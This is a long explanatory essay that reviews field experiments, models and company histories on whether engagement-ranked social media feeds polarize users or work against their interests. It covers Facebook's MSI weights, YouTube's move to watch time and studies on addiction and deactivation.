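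| Nyhan and colleagues | 23,377 Facebook users | 3 months | A third less like-minded content | No significant change in attitudes |
| Gauthier and colleagues, on | 1,206 X users | 7 weeks | Chronological to ranked | Policy and news views 0.12 standard deviations more conservative; no change in affective polarization |
| Gauthier and colleagues, off | 3,759 X users | 7 weeks | Ranked to chronological | No significant change in attitudes |
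| Piccardi and colleagues, fewer | 727 X users | 7 days | 91% fewer hostile posts | 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party |
| Piccardi and colleagues, more | 529 X users | 7 days | 23% more hostile posts | 2.5 degrees colder toward the other party |
| Stray, Baker and colleagues | 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X | 6 months | Five rankers that favoured constructive posts or news | Gap between the parties 1.5 degrees smaller |

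### YouTube and the rabbit hole

Many claims about radicalization concern YouTube. The usual story is that someone watches a mainstream political video, the site recommends a slightly more extreme one, and after many such steps the viewer has gone down a "rabbit hole". Much of the early evidence came from people noting what the site recommended to them, as the researcher cited by Quanta did.

More systematic studies followed. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) cites a 2020 audit by Ribeiro and colleagues, which traced routes toward radical channels through YouTube's recommendations, and 2021 work by Hosseinmardi and colleagues, who examined what a panel of real users watched. An audit like Ribeiro's shows which routes exist, but finding out how many people take them, and why, requires data on viewers. Gauthier and colleagues write that several studies of Google's search engine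 and YouTube found little evidence of filter bubbles, meaning feeds that shut out opposing views.

Many audits use bots, which are accounts programmed to watch certain videos. Bots that watch partisan videos do get recommended more of them. But in *From "Filter Bubbles", "Echo Chambers", and "Rabbit Holes" to "Feedback Loops"*, Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023) warn that such bots can greatly overstate how much extreme content real people get, because people are less rigid in what they watch. Suppose it takes ten clicks in a row on the most extreme video available to reach a violent channel. A bot programmed to make that choice every time always gets there, but a person who makes it 30% of the time would get there in about six of every million tries.

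Bots also don't have opinions to change, so a group of researchers tested the effect on people's opinions. They built a site that looked like YouTube and let people choose what to watch from recommendations that were either balanced or slanted to one side. Their four experiments, published in 2025, covered two political issues and included just under 9,000 people in total. The slanted recommendations had no detectable polarizing effect on attitudes in the short term. The researchers said they couldn't rule out effects from long exposure, or on small groups of vulnerable users.

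A feed could radicalize a small, vulnerable minority without any of the trials in this section detecting it. If it radicalized one user in 10,000 and had no effect on the rest, that would still be 20,000 people on a platform with 200 million users.

Other laboratory work has found a larger effect. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) describes a controlled experiment in which a ranking that both rewarded engagement and adapted to the user increased audience polarization and consumption of ideologically extreme items. The consumption result concerns what people choose to read, which can change more easily than what they believe.

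### More extreme, or just different?

Russell claims that the algorithm makes people more predictable, and that it tends to do so by making them more extreme. The X trial is the best evidence that a deployed feed changes political views, but the shift was to the right, which isn't the same as becoming more extreme.

Suppose four users have views of −2, −1, 1 and 2 on a scale where 0 is the political centre and positive numbers are conservative. If a feed moves all of them 0.5 to the right, the two conservatives become more extreme and the two liberals less so, and their average distance from the centre stays at 1.5. If the feed moves only the two conservatives, that average rises to 1.75. Gauthier and colleagues' results look more like the second case, because Democrats hardly moved. The trial therefore gives some support to premise 4 for opinions on issues, but that support rests on a subgroup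 comparison that the researchers consider unreliable.

Affective polarization and party loyalty didn't change. The University of St. Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026) suggests that opinions about current events may shift faster than political identities, which could take much longer than a few weeks to change. This is plausible, but the trial can't confirm it.

None of these trials measured whether people became more predictable. A platform could test this by comparing how accurately a model forecasts clicks for users after months on a ranked feed and for similar users on a chronological one. Engagement rose when people on X switched to the ranked feed, but better matching of posts to their existing interests would also raise it. They also followed new activists, but they may just have discovered ones they already agreed with.

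It also isn't obvious that extreme users are more predictable in the way Russell supposes. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani cite research in which strong partisans were more likely than moderates to engage with content from the other side. They may be reading it to attack it. This fits Epstein and co-authors' finding that X's algorithm favoured posts that conflicted with users' values. According to Petrova (2026), in *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values*, the researchers think this may happen because people reply to posts they dislike, and the effect was stronger for left-leaning users. Partisans who reply to argue are still valuable to a platform that counts replies, but a feed that shows them opposing views doesn't look much like an echo chamber.

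The trials also don't clearly show that polarizing content gets the most engagement. Piccardi and colleagues found that people engaged more with political posts than with other posts, but no more with hostile political posts than with moderate ones. Stray, Baker and colleagues found that their rankers lowered the time people spent on Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day and on Reddit by 0.2, but raised it on X by 0.32. But they also cite several earlier studies, including a field experiment on toxic content, in which toxic posts or posts attacking the other side got more engagement. If the pattern varies this much, a system that learned to raise its score by changing users' politics might push them toward the extremes on one platform but not on another.

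### From individuals to a whole society

Russell attributes changes in whole societies, including the resurgence of fascism, to feed algorithms. Each field trial changes the feeds of a few thousand people, so, like a company's A/B tests, it misses any effect that also reaches the control group.

Experiments that switch users to a chronological feed miss the effect of ranking on the people who write the posts. Clementson (2026) argues in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* that posters learn which messages ranked feeds reward, and that over time this changes the supply of information for everyone. A user who switches to a chronological feed still reads posts by people who have spent years learning what the algorithm promotes. Munger made a similar objection to the Meta trials in his newsletter, *Never Met a Science*. He thinks that the feedback producers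 get from their audiences is by far the largest effect of social media, and that the researchers looked for it in the wrong place.

In *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?*, Tom Cunningham, an economist who used to work at Facebook and Twitter, tries to estimate how much the Meta trials understate social media's total effect. Three of the trials changed affective polarization by less than 0.03 standard deviations, while the country became more polarized by 1.1 standard deviations over 40 years. He describes the trials as cutting one person's exposure to political content on Facebook by 15% for a month and a half, without changing what that person's friends and family saw. They also took place after Facebook had already greatly reduced partisan content. He therefore guesses that the total effect is 10 or 20 times larger than the trials would measure. Twenty times 0.03 is 0.6,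 more than half of the national increase, and Cunningham considers the trials consistent even with social media being responsible for all of it.

That doesn't mean social media is responsible, and Cunningham thinks it probably accounts for less than half. Polarization in the US was rising for 20 years before social media existed, and much of the growth since 2014 was among people without internet access. Cable television and talk radio also spread partisan arguments. He also argues that other countries haven't seen a similar increase, but this is more open to dispute, because Stray, Baker and colleagues cite research showing long-term increases in some of them.

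Only the platforms could run a trial that measured these wider effects. It would have to change the feed for entire communities at once, including the local politicians, journalists and activists who post there, and compare them with communities that kept the old feed. It would also need to last long enough for these people to notice that different posts were succeeding.

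## Do engagement-driven feeds work against their users' interests?

Premise 5 of Russell's argument is that the changes feeds produce are against users' own interests. Testing this requires a way to measure those interests, and people who build recommender systems don't agree on one. In an online discussion of whether such systems are aligned with their users, an engineer who works on Netflix's recommender didn't know what "aligned" meant, because nobody had explained how to measure it. The engineer thought the systems were already aligned in the basic sense that people would certainly prefer recommendations from Netflix and YouTube to a random selection.

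Someone else in the discussion wasn't sure even of that. They had been trying to turn off YouTube's recommendations, which kept them on the site longer than they wanted, and suggested asking, as a minimal test, whether the user is better off because the recommender exists. The engineer was comparing the feed with a random one and looking at what people choose, while this person compared it with no recommendations and looked at how people want to spend their time. Whether a feed serves its users depends on both the measure and the comparison.

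### Four measures of a user's interests

Suppose Maria opens a video app with a ranked feed at 9 p.m. to find a recipe and puts her phone down at 10:30. On another evening, she uses a chronological version of the same app. The table shows four ways to judge the ranked feed, with invented results.

| Measure | What we learn about Maria | Verdict on the ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Revealed preferences | She watches 60 videos, against 20 in the chronological feed | Much better |
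| Stated preferences | She says she wanted to see 60% of the videos, against 58% | About the same |
| Reflection | Looking back, she wishes she had stopped at half past nine | Worse |
| Well-being | Her mood over a month is the same with either feed | No difference |

Economists have traditionally trusted revealed preferences most, because what people say in a survey may not predict what they do, and some people give the answer they think the researcher wants. The Netflix engineer similarly said that people say they want uplifting documentaries and then watch reality shows about crime, and that only a small fraction of them rate anything. The engineer asked what we should conclude about people's wants if Netflix followed their stated preferences and more of them cancelled. The engineer also pointed out that Netflix earns its money from subscriptions, so it does well only if people think the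 service is worth paying for. That defence is weaker for a free feed funded by advertising, which takes people's time instead of their money.

Well-being is also an incomplete measure of users' interests. Someone may choose to follow distressing news from a war because it matters to them, and wouldn't want a feed to improve their mood by hiding it.

Khosrowi and Beck (2026) argue in *Like It or Not* that research on recommender systems has never developed a coherent account of how choice, preference and welfare are related. The usual justification for a recommender is that it estimates people's preferences and uses them to pick items that are good for them. This assumes that people's choices reveal the relevant preferences, and that satisfying those preferences makes them better off. Khosrowi and Beck say the field relies on old economic theories that behavioural scientists and philosophers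 have since undermined. If they are right, a company can't use clicks to show that its feed serves users, and critics can't show that a feed is misaligned with its users without saying which preferences count.

*Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026), a paper on recommending places to visit, suggests asking whether following a recommendation would leave the user better off than their next-best alternative. Two people who visit the same places may differ in how much they mind the journey, so a system can't tell from their visits alone whether a trip was worth it for each of them. For Maria, the next-best alternative to the sixtieth video might be sleep, or it might be a similar app.

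All four measures become harder to interpret if the feed has changed the person. Brown (2025) argues in *Recommended Selves* that recommendation algorithms can influence who people are as well as what they do. Bob came to want conspiracy theories only after a system had shown him one, and in cases like his, neither the earlier preferences nor the later ones are a safe standard for judging the feed.

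Mood surveys are less exposed to the problem because respondents don't judge the content, although a feed could still change how people describe their own moods. None of the experiments below tracked people's preferences from before they first used a feed, so the experiments test whether feeds serve users whose preferences the feeds may already have helped shape.

### When more engagement means less welfare

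A feed can also fail people without changing them. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) imagine a party host who notices that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may have loved the chips or may have been hoping that somebody would take the bowl away, and the well-meaning host can't tell which from the empty bowl. The researchers likewise assume a platform whose only goal is to make its users happy, so any failure comes from how it interprets their behaviour rather than from the pursuit of profit.

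In their model each user has two parts. One, "system 1", is impulsive and responds only to the current item. The other, "system 2", thinks ahead, and the researchers treat its preferences as what the user really wants. The user goes through items one at a time, as follows:

1. While system 2 is still interested, each item is worth v to it on average.
2. Each item also costs W, which is the value of whatever else the user could be doing.
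3. After each item, system 2 stays interested with probability q. Once it loses interest, further items are worth nothing to it.
4. After each item, system 1 wants another with probability p, which the researchers call "moreishness". If it does, the user carries on, whatever system 2 would prefer.

System 2 wants 1/(1−q) items on average, and gains v − W from each. After that, the user is stuck for another p/(1−p) items on average and loses W on each. So:

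session length = 1/(1−q) + p/(1−p)

welfare = (v − W)/(1−q) − W × p/(1−p)

Suppose W is 1, v is 2 and q is 0.8. System 2 then wants five items, and the platform gradually makes its content more moreish.

| Moreishness (p) | Items per session | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| Above 5/6 | 0, because the user quits | 0 |

The platform sees only session length, and each change lengthens the session, so each looks like an improvement until the user suddenly stops coming. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the only thing that changes is moreishness (how strongly content tempts users to keep going), the user's welfare is always exactly zero at the setting with the most engagement.

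Suppose the platform instead improves its content, so that p stays at 0 and q rises to 0.9. Sessions again reach ten items, but welfare rises to 10. Two feeds can therefore hold people for the same length of time but differ greatly in how much they benefit them, and Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that a platform can't distinguish the two from session lengths alone.

Moreishness isn't always bad in the model, because the posts that tempt people may also be the ones they enjoy. If the value of an item rises from 2 toward 3 as p rises from 0 toward 1, welfare peaks at about 6.5 when p is about 0.55. Engagement rises along with welfare up to that point, but it keeps rising until p is about 0.9, when sessions last 14 to 15 items and welfare is back to zero.

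Engagement can also be a misleading measure of welfare when users aren't acting on impulse. A long series of instructional videos may keep people watching when one short video would have told them what they needed. But if none of the content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, maximizing engagement comes close to maximizing welfare. The researchers compare such content to salad, which a host can safely refill.

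This is close to Altman's picture of feeds, and it too supports only the modest version of Russell's claim. In the model, a feed can be much worse than it could have been but not worse than no feed, because users correctly foresee how much a visit will be worth on average and stay away if that value is negative. Real people might still end up worse off than with no feed if they misjudge how long they will stay or have some other reason for not leaving.

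Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that a platform could look for moreish content by surveying people after sessions of different lengths. If satisfaction rises with length at first and then falls, the content is probably valuable but too hard to put down. A platform could also ask people how long they had wanted to spend. It shouldn't simply minimize the time people regret spending, though, because people who never open the app would have no time on it to regret.

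### How much use do people regret?

The best estimate of unwanted use comes from a 2020 experiment reported in *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021). About 2,000 American adults installed an Android app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The researchers then randomly assigned two treatments.

One treatment was a bonus of $2.50 for every hour people cut from their use over three weeks. It reduced use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, people who had received the bonus still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group, and in the next three weeks, 12 minutes less. Using the apps less had made people want them less, which is evidence of habit.

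The other treatment let people set daily time limits for each app, which they mostly couldn't override on the spot. Nobody paid them to use the limits, but 78% set limits that constrained their use and kept them until the final weeks. Their use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, people were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks, which they would have no reason to do if they fully controlled their own use.

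Going over one's limit today also strengthens the habit, which increases use tomorrow, so the long-run effect of poor self-control is larger than 22 minutes. The researchers fitted an economic model to these results and estimated the effect at 48 minutes a day, or 31% of all use. This estimate depends on assumptions about how habits fade, but most of the alternatives the researchers tried made it larger.

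*Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief about the same experiment, reports that self-control problems added less than ten minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%, so the average of 48 minutes describes few people well. Most participants said their phones made their lives better, but 19% said they made them worse.

In the brief, the researchers also estimate that overuse costs each person about $4.62 every three weeks, or about $20 billion a year across American social media users. But estimates of the value people in the US get from a single platform, based on how much money they would accept to give it up, range from $50 billion to more than $300 billion a year. By this measure, people still benefit overall, even though feeds take more of their time than they want to give. The model of impulsive users allows the same result.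 With the numbers in the table above, a session in which 31% of the items were unwanted would last about seven items and give the user a welfare of about 2.8, a little over half of what it could have been.

The experiment has weaknesses. It took place early in the Covid pandemic, and its participants weren't representative of American adults, though weighting the results to match the population makes the effect of poor self-control larger. The surveys also guided people through setting limits, which probably increased the effect. Short videos have become far more common since 2020.

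A bigger gap for premise 5 is that the experiment didn't change anyone's ranking, so it can't show how much of the overuse comes from ranking. People can lose track of time in a chronological feed too, and the 31% includes web browsers. The experiment does show that a large part of engagement isn't what people want on reflection, which makes engagement a poor proxy for their interests.

### Do people want the posts that ranking picks?

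Smitha Milli, Micah Carroll and co-authors compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a chronological one in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users and collected the first ten tweets the engagement-based algorithm would have shown each person, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then read all of the tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter.

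The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed (by 0.47 standard deviations), and were more partisan (0.24) and more hostile to the reader's political opponents or allies (0.24). Among political tweets alone, 62% of those the algorithm chose expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems*, a separate study, also found that the ranking amplified emotionally charged and toxic tweets.

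Readers reported more anger, sadness and anxiety after reading the posts the algorithm chose, but also more happiness. This was the only result Milli and colleagues predicted wrongly. They had expected people to feel better, reasoning that a company that tests for retention would learn to leave its users in a good mood.

On stated preferences, Twitter's algorithm did slightly better overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but worse on political tweets, by 0.18. Twitter's own tests had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site, so they were spending more time with a feed they hardly preferred and whose political posts they liked less. The evidence against the algorithm is limited to politics, where it chose angrier posts than people said they wanted, and doesn't show that the feed as a whole gave people what they didn't want.

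The researchers also ranked the roughly 20 tweets each person had rated by how much that person wanted to see them, and kept the top ten. These were less angry and less partisan than the tweets the algorithm chose. But nearly all of the improvement came from removing tweets by the other political side and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Tweets that attacked the other side were about as common as before. A feed based on what people say they want might therefore suit them better but do little for society, which may need people to hear from their opponents.

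That finding comes from a very small pool of tweets, half of which the algorithm had already selected for engagement, so there may have been few civil posts by opponents to choose from. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall. They were asked only about the first ten tweets at one moment, so the results don't show how people would feel after a year with either feed.

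### Do feeds match people's values?

Asking people about single posts may not show whether their feed as a whole reflects what they care about in life. Two studies of X used a language model to judge which of 19 basic human values each post expressed. The values come from a standard list developed by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz and include caring, tradition, achievement and pleasure.

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), which 404 Media and Petrova reported on, ranked 19 values by their importance to each participant. The study then measured how closely other rankings of these values matched the participant's own, where a correlation of 1 means that two rankings are identical, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that one reverses the other. The average correlation was 0.30 for the values in posts from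 accounts that participants followed, and −0.15 for the values that the algorithm was more likely to amplify.

The mismatch was much larger for Democrats (a correlation of −0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). When the researchers repeated the study, they again found a mismatch for Democrats but a slight match for Republicans. So the evidence that X's feed runs against its users' values applies mainly to Democrats, and even for them the correlation is modest.

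People's own engagement gives some support to the researchers' explanation that users reply to posts they dislike. Likes and reposts matched people's values fairly well, but replies hardly did, and Democrats' replies went slightly against their values. In the code Twitter published in 2023, a predicted reply could count up to 27 times as much as a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues say the explanation still needs to be tested in experiments, and their own engagement data come from just 149 people.

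*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) examined what people would choose if they could set the values in their feeds themselves. It found that pleasure and novelty appeared most strongly in people's For You feeds. Values with a personal focus were more than twice as strong as those with a social focus, such as caring and equality.

The researchers then gave people a slider for each value, running from −1 to 1. To score a post, they multiplied its rating on each value by the user's setting for that value and added the results, much as X multiplies predicted actions by weights. Someone who set caring to 1 and power to −1 would see kind posts rise and boastful ones sink. The settings of the 47 people who could adjust all 19 sliders mostly resembled the values they had reported in a questionnaire. The order of the resulting feeds was almost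 unrelated to X's, with an average correlation of 0.06.

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that current ranking doesn't reflect the values people want to see. But a near-zero correlation between the engagement ranking and those values means that the ranking ignores them, not that it works against them. A feed sorted by post length would probably score about the same. The researchers only reordered posts that X's algorithm had already selected, and they tested whether people could recognize the feed that matched their settings, not whether they liked it better. People chose correctly 63% of the time, against 50% for guessing, so the two feeds evidently didn't look very different to many of them.

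The two studies measured different things, so their findings can both be true. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues counted which values were in X's feed and found that it was strongest on pleasure and novelty. Epstein and colleagues asked which values made a post from a followed account more likely to get there, and found that the algorithm gave its biggest boost to tradition, security and obeying rules. A feed can be mostly entertainment while its ranking favours posts about crime and national security over posts about kindness.

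### What happens when people leave

Researchers can measure a platform's effect on well-being by paying people to stop using it and then asking how they feel. The largest such experiment was part of the same collaboration with Meta as the 2020 election trials. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. They offered a random 27% of them $150 to stay off it for the six weeks before the election, and paid the rest $25 to stay off for just the first week. Afterwards, everyone reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks.

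Leaving Facebook improved a combined score of emotional state by 0.060 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 52nd percentile. Leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041, but this result wasn't statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing many outcomes. For comparison, psychological interventions such as therapy improve emotional state by about 0.27 standard deviations on average, according to a review the researchers cite. The Facebook effect seemed to come from people over 35, and the Instagram effect from women aged 18 to 24. The researchers hadn't planned these subgroup comparisons in advance, so these results need further testing.

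These effects are small but consistent with earlier work. A four-week break from Facebook improved well-being by 0.09 in one experiment, and the bonus for using apps less in the 2020 study of habits improved it by the same amount. Most of the gain from the bonus came from better concentration, and the changes in happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety weren't significant.

Phone records help explain why the effects are so small. People who left Instagram spent all the time they saved on other apps, and people who left Facebook spent most of it that way. The experiment therefore measured whether Facebook is worse than other apps, which is a much weaker test than whether it is worse than an evening with friends. It also did not isolate the effect of ranking, since people who leave lose their friends' posts and groups as well as the algorithm. It included only people willing to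 quit for $25 a week, which probably excludes those who value the platform most.

Experiments on individuals may also understate the harm. In the *World Happiness Report 2026*, from the University of Oxford's Wellbeing Research Centre, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein describes "product traps", products that people use mainly because others do. He cites a study in which many young people would have wanted a significant amount of money to stop using Instagram and TikTok, but would also have paid to remove both apps from their community.

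People can have a reason to keep using a feed that makes them worse off than no feed would, even if they aren't impulsive. Suppose a student's wellbeing is 10 when everyone at school uses an app, 5 if the student alone quits and misses jokes and invitations, and 12 if the app doesn't exist. Each student stays because quitting alone would be worse, although all of them would be better off if the app didn't exist. The app would look beneficial if judged by revealed preferences or by an experiment that removed one student. But this problem is caused by other people's presence on the platform, which a better ranking wouldn't remove.

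### The dispute over adolescents

The experiments above studied adults, but most of the public argument is about teenagers. Haidt and Rausch (2026), two leading critics of social media, set out their case in *Social media is harming adolescents* at the request of the *World Happiness Report*'s editors. They present seven lines of evidence, including surveys of young people and their parents, companies' internal documents, studies that follow people over time, and experiments in which people cut their use. They call the evidence of direct harms such as cyberbullying and sexual extortion overwhelming, and the evidence of indirect harms such as depression compelling.

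Haidt and Rausch separate two questions that people often confuse. They conclude that social media is not reasonably safe for children, and that its spread in the early 2010s contributed substantially to the rise in mental illness among young people in many Western countries. Someone could accept the first conclusion and doubt the second, because a product can badly hurt many children without being the main reason that national rates of mental illness rose.

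In another chapter of the report, Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski are more cautious about the strength of the research. They compared three prominent reviews of social media and adolescent mental health that had reached different conclusions and recommended different policies. The reviews cited similar kinds of research, but less than 1% of their sources overlapped. They also differed in how accurately they cited studies and how openly they acknowledged limitations. Experts may therefore disagree partly because they read different studies.

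New survey data support parts of both positions. In 47 countries, 15-year-olds who used social media for more than seven hours a day were less satisfied with their lives than those who used it for less than an hour. The gap was almost a point out of ten for girls in Western Europe, about half that for girls elsewhere, and roughly zero for boys outside Western Europe. But light users reported higher well-being than those who used no social media, according to the Wellbeing Research Centre (2026). For girls in the UK and Ireland, a strong sense of belonging at school made about four times as much difference as low use of social media. These are correlations, and unhappy teenagers may use social media more because they are unhappy.

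The editors conclude that heavy use is an important reason, though not the only one, that well-being has fallen among young people in English-speaking countries and Western Europe. Allcott and colleagues note that in March 2026 a court found Meta and Google liable for deliberately designing addictive platforms.

The finding most relevant to ranking comes from surveys in Latin America, where platforms built mainly for keeping in touch were associated with greater happiness, while platforms that rely on algorithmic feeds tended to be associated with less happiness among heavy users. Premise 5 would predict this pattern. But the platforms also differ in other ways, such as how much they feature influencers and invite people to compare themselves with others, and the surveys can't separate those effects from the effect of ranking.

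## What happened when companies changed the objective?

According to premise 6 of Russell's argument, the harm comes from the fixed objective that people give the machine. This flaw is less serious if a company can easily notice a bad objective and replace it. YouTube and Facebook have both replaced their objectives, and a good deal is now public about what they gained and lost.

### YouTube: clicks, watch time and surveys

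Until March 2012, YouTube recommended videos based on how many clicks they got. YouTube's *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (2012) compared this to suggesting a television show because many people had briefly flipped past it. To deal with the clickbait this encouraged, the company made watch time its leading signal.

After the switch, views fell by almost 20% in a day, according to Businessworld's interview with Cristos Goodrow, who helped build the recommender. Watch time then rose sharply, and most of the videos with misleading thumbnails began to disappear. Business Insider later reported that YouTube's watch time had kept growing by 50% a year.

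YouTube also said, in *Why We Focus on Watch Time*, that it now favoured videos that lengthened the whole viewing session, including what people watched after the next video. It took longer viewing as a sign that people were happier. But sessions also get longer when people can't stop watching, as in Kleinberg and colleagues' model. So the switch served the company's interests, but it remained unclear whether the system was aligned with its users.

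By 2019, YouTube was working on another measure, "quality watch time", after failing to curb the spread of toxic videos. Fortune (2019) reported that it hadn't yet settled how the measure would work. In a 2021 post on YouTube's blog, Goodrow said he had sometimes stayed up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language, and described a measure called "valued watchtime". YouTube asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts the time they spent on it only if they give it four or five. It also trains a model on the answers to predict how other viewers would respond. The post includes no figures for how much the surveys changed what people watched.

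Surveys don't solve every problem with watch time because, as Goodrow pointed out, someone may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat. For news and similar topics, YouTube therefore overrides its predictions of what viewers want with scores from a model trained on human judgements of accuracy and reputation. In 2019 it began demoting videos that came close to breaking its rules. The time people in the US spent watching such videos through recommendations, rather than subscriptions, then fell by 70%.

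### Facebook and meaningful interactions

In 2017, Facebook's users were commenting, liking and resharing less, and writing fewer posts of their own. In January 2018 the company changed its ranking to favour what it called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Mosseri (2018), in *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here’s What’s Changing*, presented this as a move away from "consuming media in isolation". Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said he expected people to spend less time on the site but find that time more valuable. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, used leaked documents to show that the company also made the change because staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook altogether.

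Engineers had little more than a month to choose the new weights. Metz reports in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* that the company surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. It also used experiments to predict how many more posts people would write if they got extra likes or comments. The resulting weights were 1 point for a like, 5 for a reaction emoji or a reshare without text, and 30 for a comment of about five words or more. The company then adjusted for how well people knew each other, multiplying the points by 0.5 for members of the same group and by 0.3 for strangers.

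If interactions between friends count in full, a family photograph with 100 likes from friends earns 100 points. A post that provokes 15 long comments between strangers earns 15 × 30 × 0.3 = 135 points, whether the strangers are helping one another or trading insults. Facebook had asked people which interactions they valued, but the documents Metz describes don't mention asking them about the content of the posts or comments.

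By the company's own measures, the change mostly worked at first. In tests run in August 2018, it slowed the fall in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day. The effect on time spent is less clear. In January 2018, Zuckerberg told investors that recent changes had cut time on Facebook by roughly 50 million hours a day (Nieman Lab), or about 5% (Fortune, 2018). Hagey and Horwitz also report a fall in time spent, but according to an internal note from November 2019 cited by Metz, MSI raised the time people spent on their News Feeds during 2018.

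In the summer of 2018, Facebook's data scientists surveyed users repeatedly and found that many thought the quality of their feeds had dropped. That autumn Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the new ranking rewarded divisive posts. One BuzzFeed post about things white people are "guilty of saying" had 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. He wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

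In November 2018 a Facebook researcher checked the complaint and found that links to BuzzFeed and 13 other popular publishers and sites got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative. The researcher concluded that the financial incentives the algorithm created did "not appear to be aligned with our mission". In April 2019, other staff reported what European political parties had told them, including an estimate by one Polish party's social media team that the change had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative. Politicians have a reason to blame an algorithm for their own tactics, and the Polish figure is a single team's estimate. But publishers and parties in several countries described the same pressure, which supports Clementson's and Munger's view that ranking has much of its effect through the people who write the posts.

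Facebook's data scientists traced part of the problem to reshares, which they found contained far too much misinformation and violent content. One component of the formula, "downstream MSI", promoted a post if people further along a chain of reshares seemed likely to comment on it or share it. Facebook reduced this component for political and health posts in the spring of 2020, after tests showed that doing so limited false content. *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, a leaked plan, also proposed a month-long test of three limits on reshares in countries at risk of violence.

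In April 2020, the team proposed extending the change to other topics. Zuckerberg was willing to test it but, according to a colleague's memo, would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". In August 2021, Facebook announced that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. Its researchers had found the problem within a year of the 2018 launch, but the company took almost three more years to begin a broad correction.

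Facebook took nearly as long to fix the weight on the "angry" emoji. In 2019, its data scientists confirmed that posts attracting angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and low-quality news. Facebook first cut the weight from 5 points to 1.5, then to zero in the autumn of 2020. Nieman Lab (2021), summarizing a *Washington Post* investigation, reported that users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence and were just as active as before. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that people had used "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry", so "love" did far more to promote posts overall. That is a fair correction to the claim that Facebook mainly promoted posts that made people angry, but the company's own test still found that the weight had done harm without making users more active.

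In a 2021 memo to staff, *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, Facebook defended the 2018 change by arguing that ranking on one platform couldn't explain polarization in a whole society. The data scientists had made a narrower claim, that the formula rewarded anger. Facebook came close to conceding part of that claim when it acknowledged in the memo that people were now more likely to see posts from a "rogue uncle" with extreme views.

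### Survey answers in the ranking formula

Recent changes have relied more on asking users directly. In October 2025, Meta updated the recommender for Reels, Facebook's short videos. Tubefilter's *Meta’s TikTok-ification continues with a new algorithm for Facebook Reels* (2025) describes a "Not Interested" button for correcting bad recommendations, and ETCentric's *Meta Updates Recommendation Algorithm for Facebook Reels* (2025) reports that the feed would show 50% more videos posted within the past day.

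Meta (2026) then described a model trained on survey answers. The company asks a random sample of Reels viewers how well a video matches their interests, on a scale from 1 to 5. When its earlier rules for guessing interests predicted a match, they were right 48.3% of the time. The new model's predicted matches are right 63.2% of the time, and it finds 66.1% of the true matches, up from 45.4%. In a test on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ones fell by 6.84%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Retention also improved, though Meta doesn't give the figure.

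On these numbers, Meta's old objective was bad for the company as well as for its users. But Meta added the predicted survey answer to its formula as one more term that modestly boosts or demotes a video, and it still judged the result partly by retention. The survey also asks whether a video matches a person's interests, not whether they are glad they watched it.

The Chinese company Kuaishou asks some viewers directly, "Are you satisfied with this video?" According to *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026), this one-tap question appears on about 0.5% of video views and fewer than 2% of people respond, so Kuaishou gets less than one answer for every 10,000 views. If engineers simply added these answers to the training data, the clicks and viewing times would outweigh them. Kuaishou therefore trains a separate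 part of the network on the answers and uses it to nudge the main model toward videos that satisfied people.

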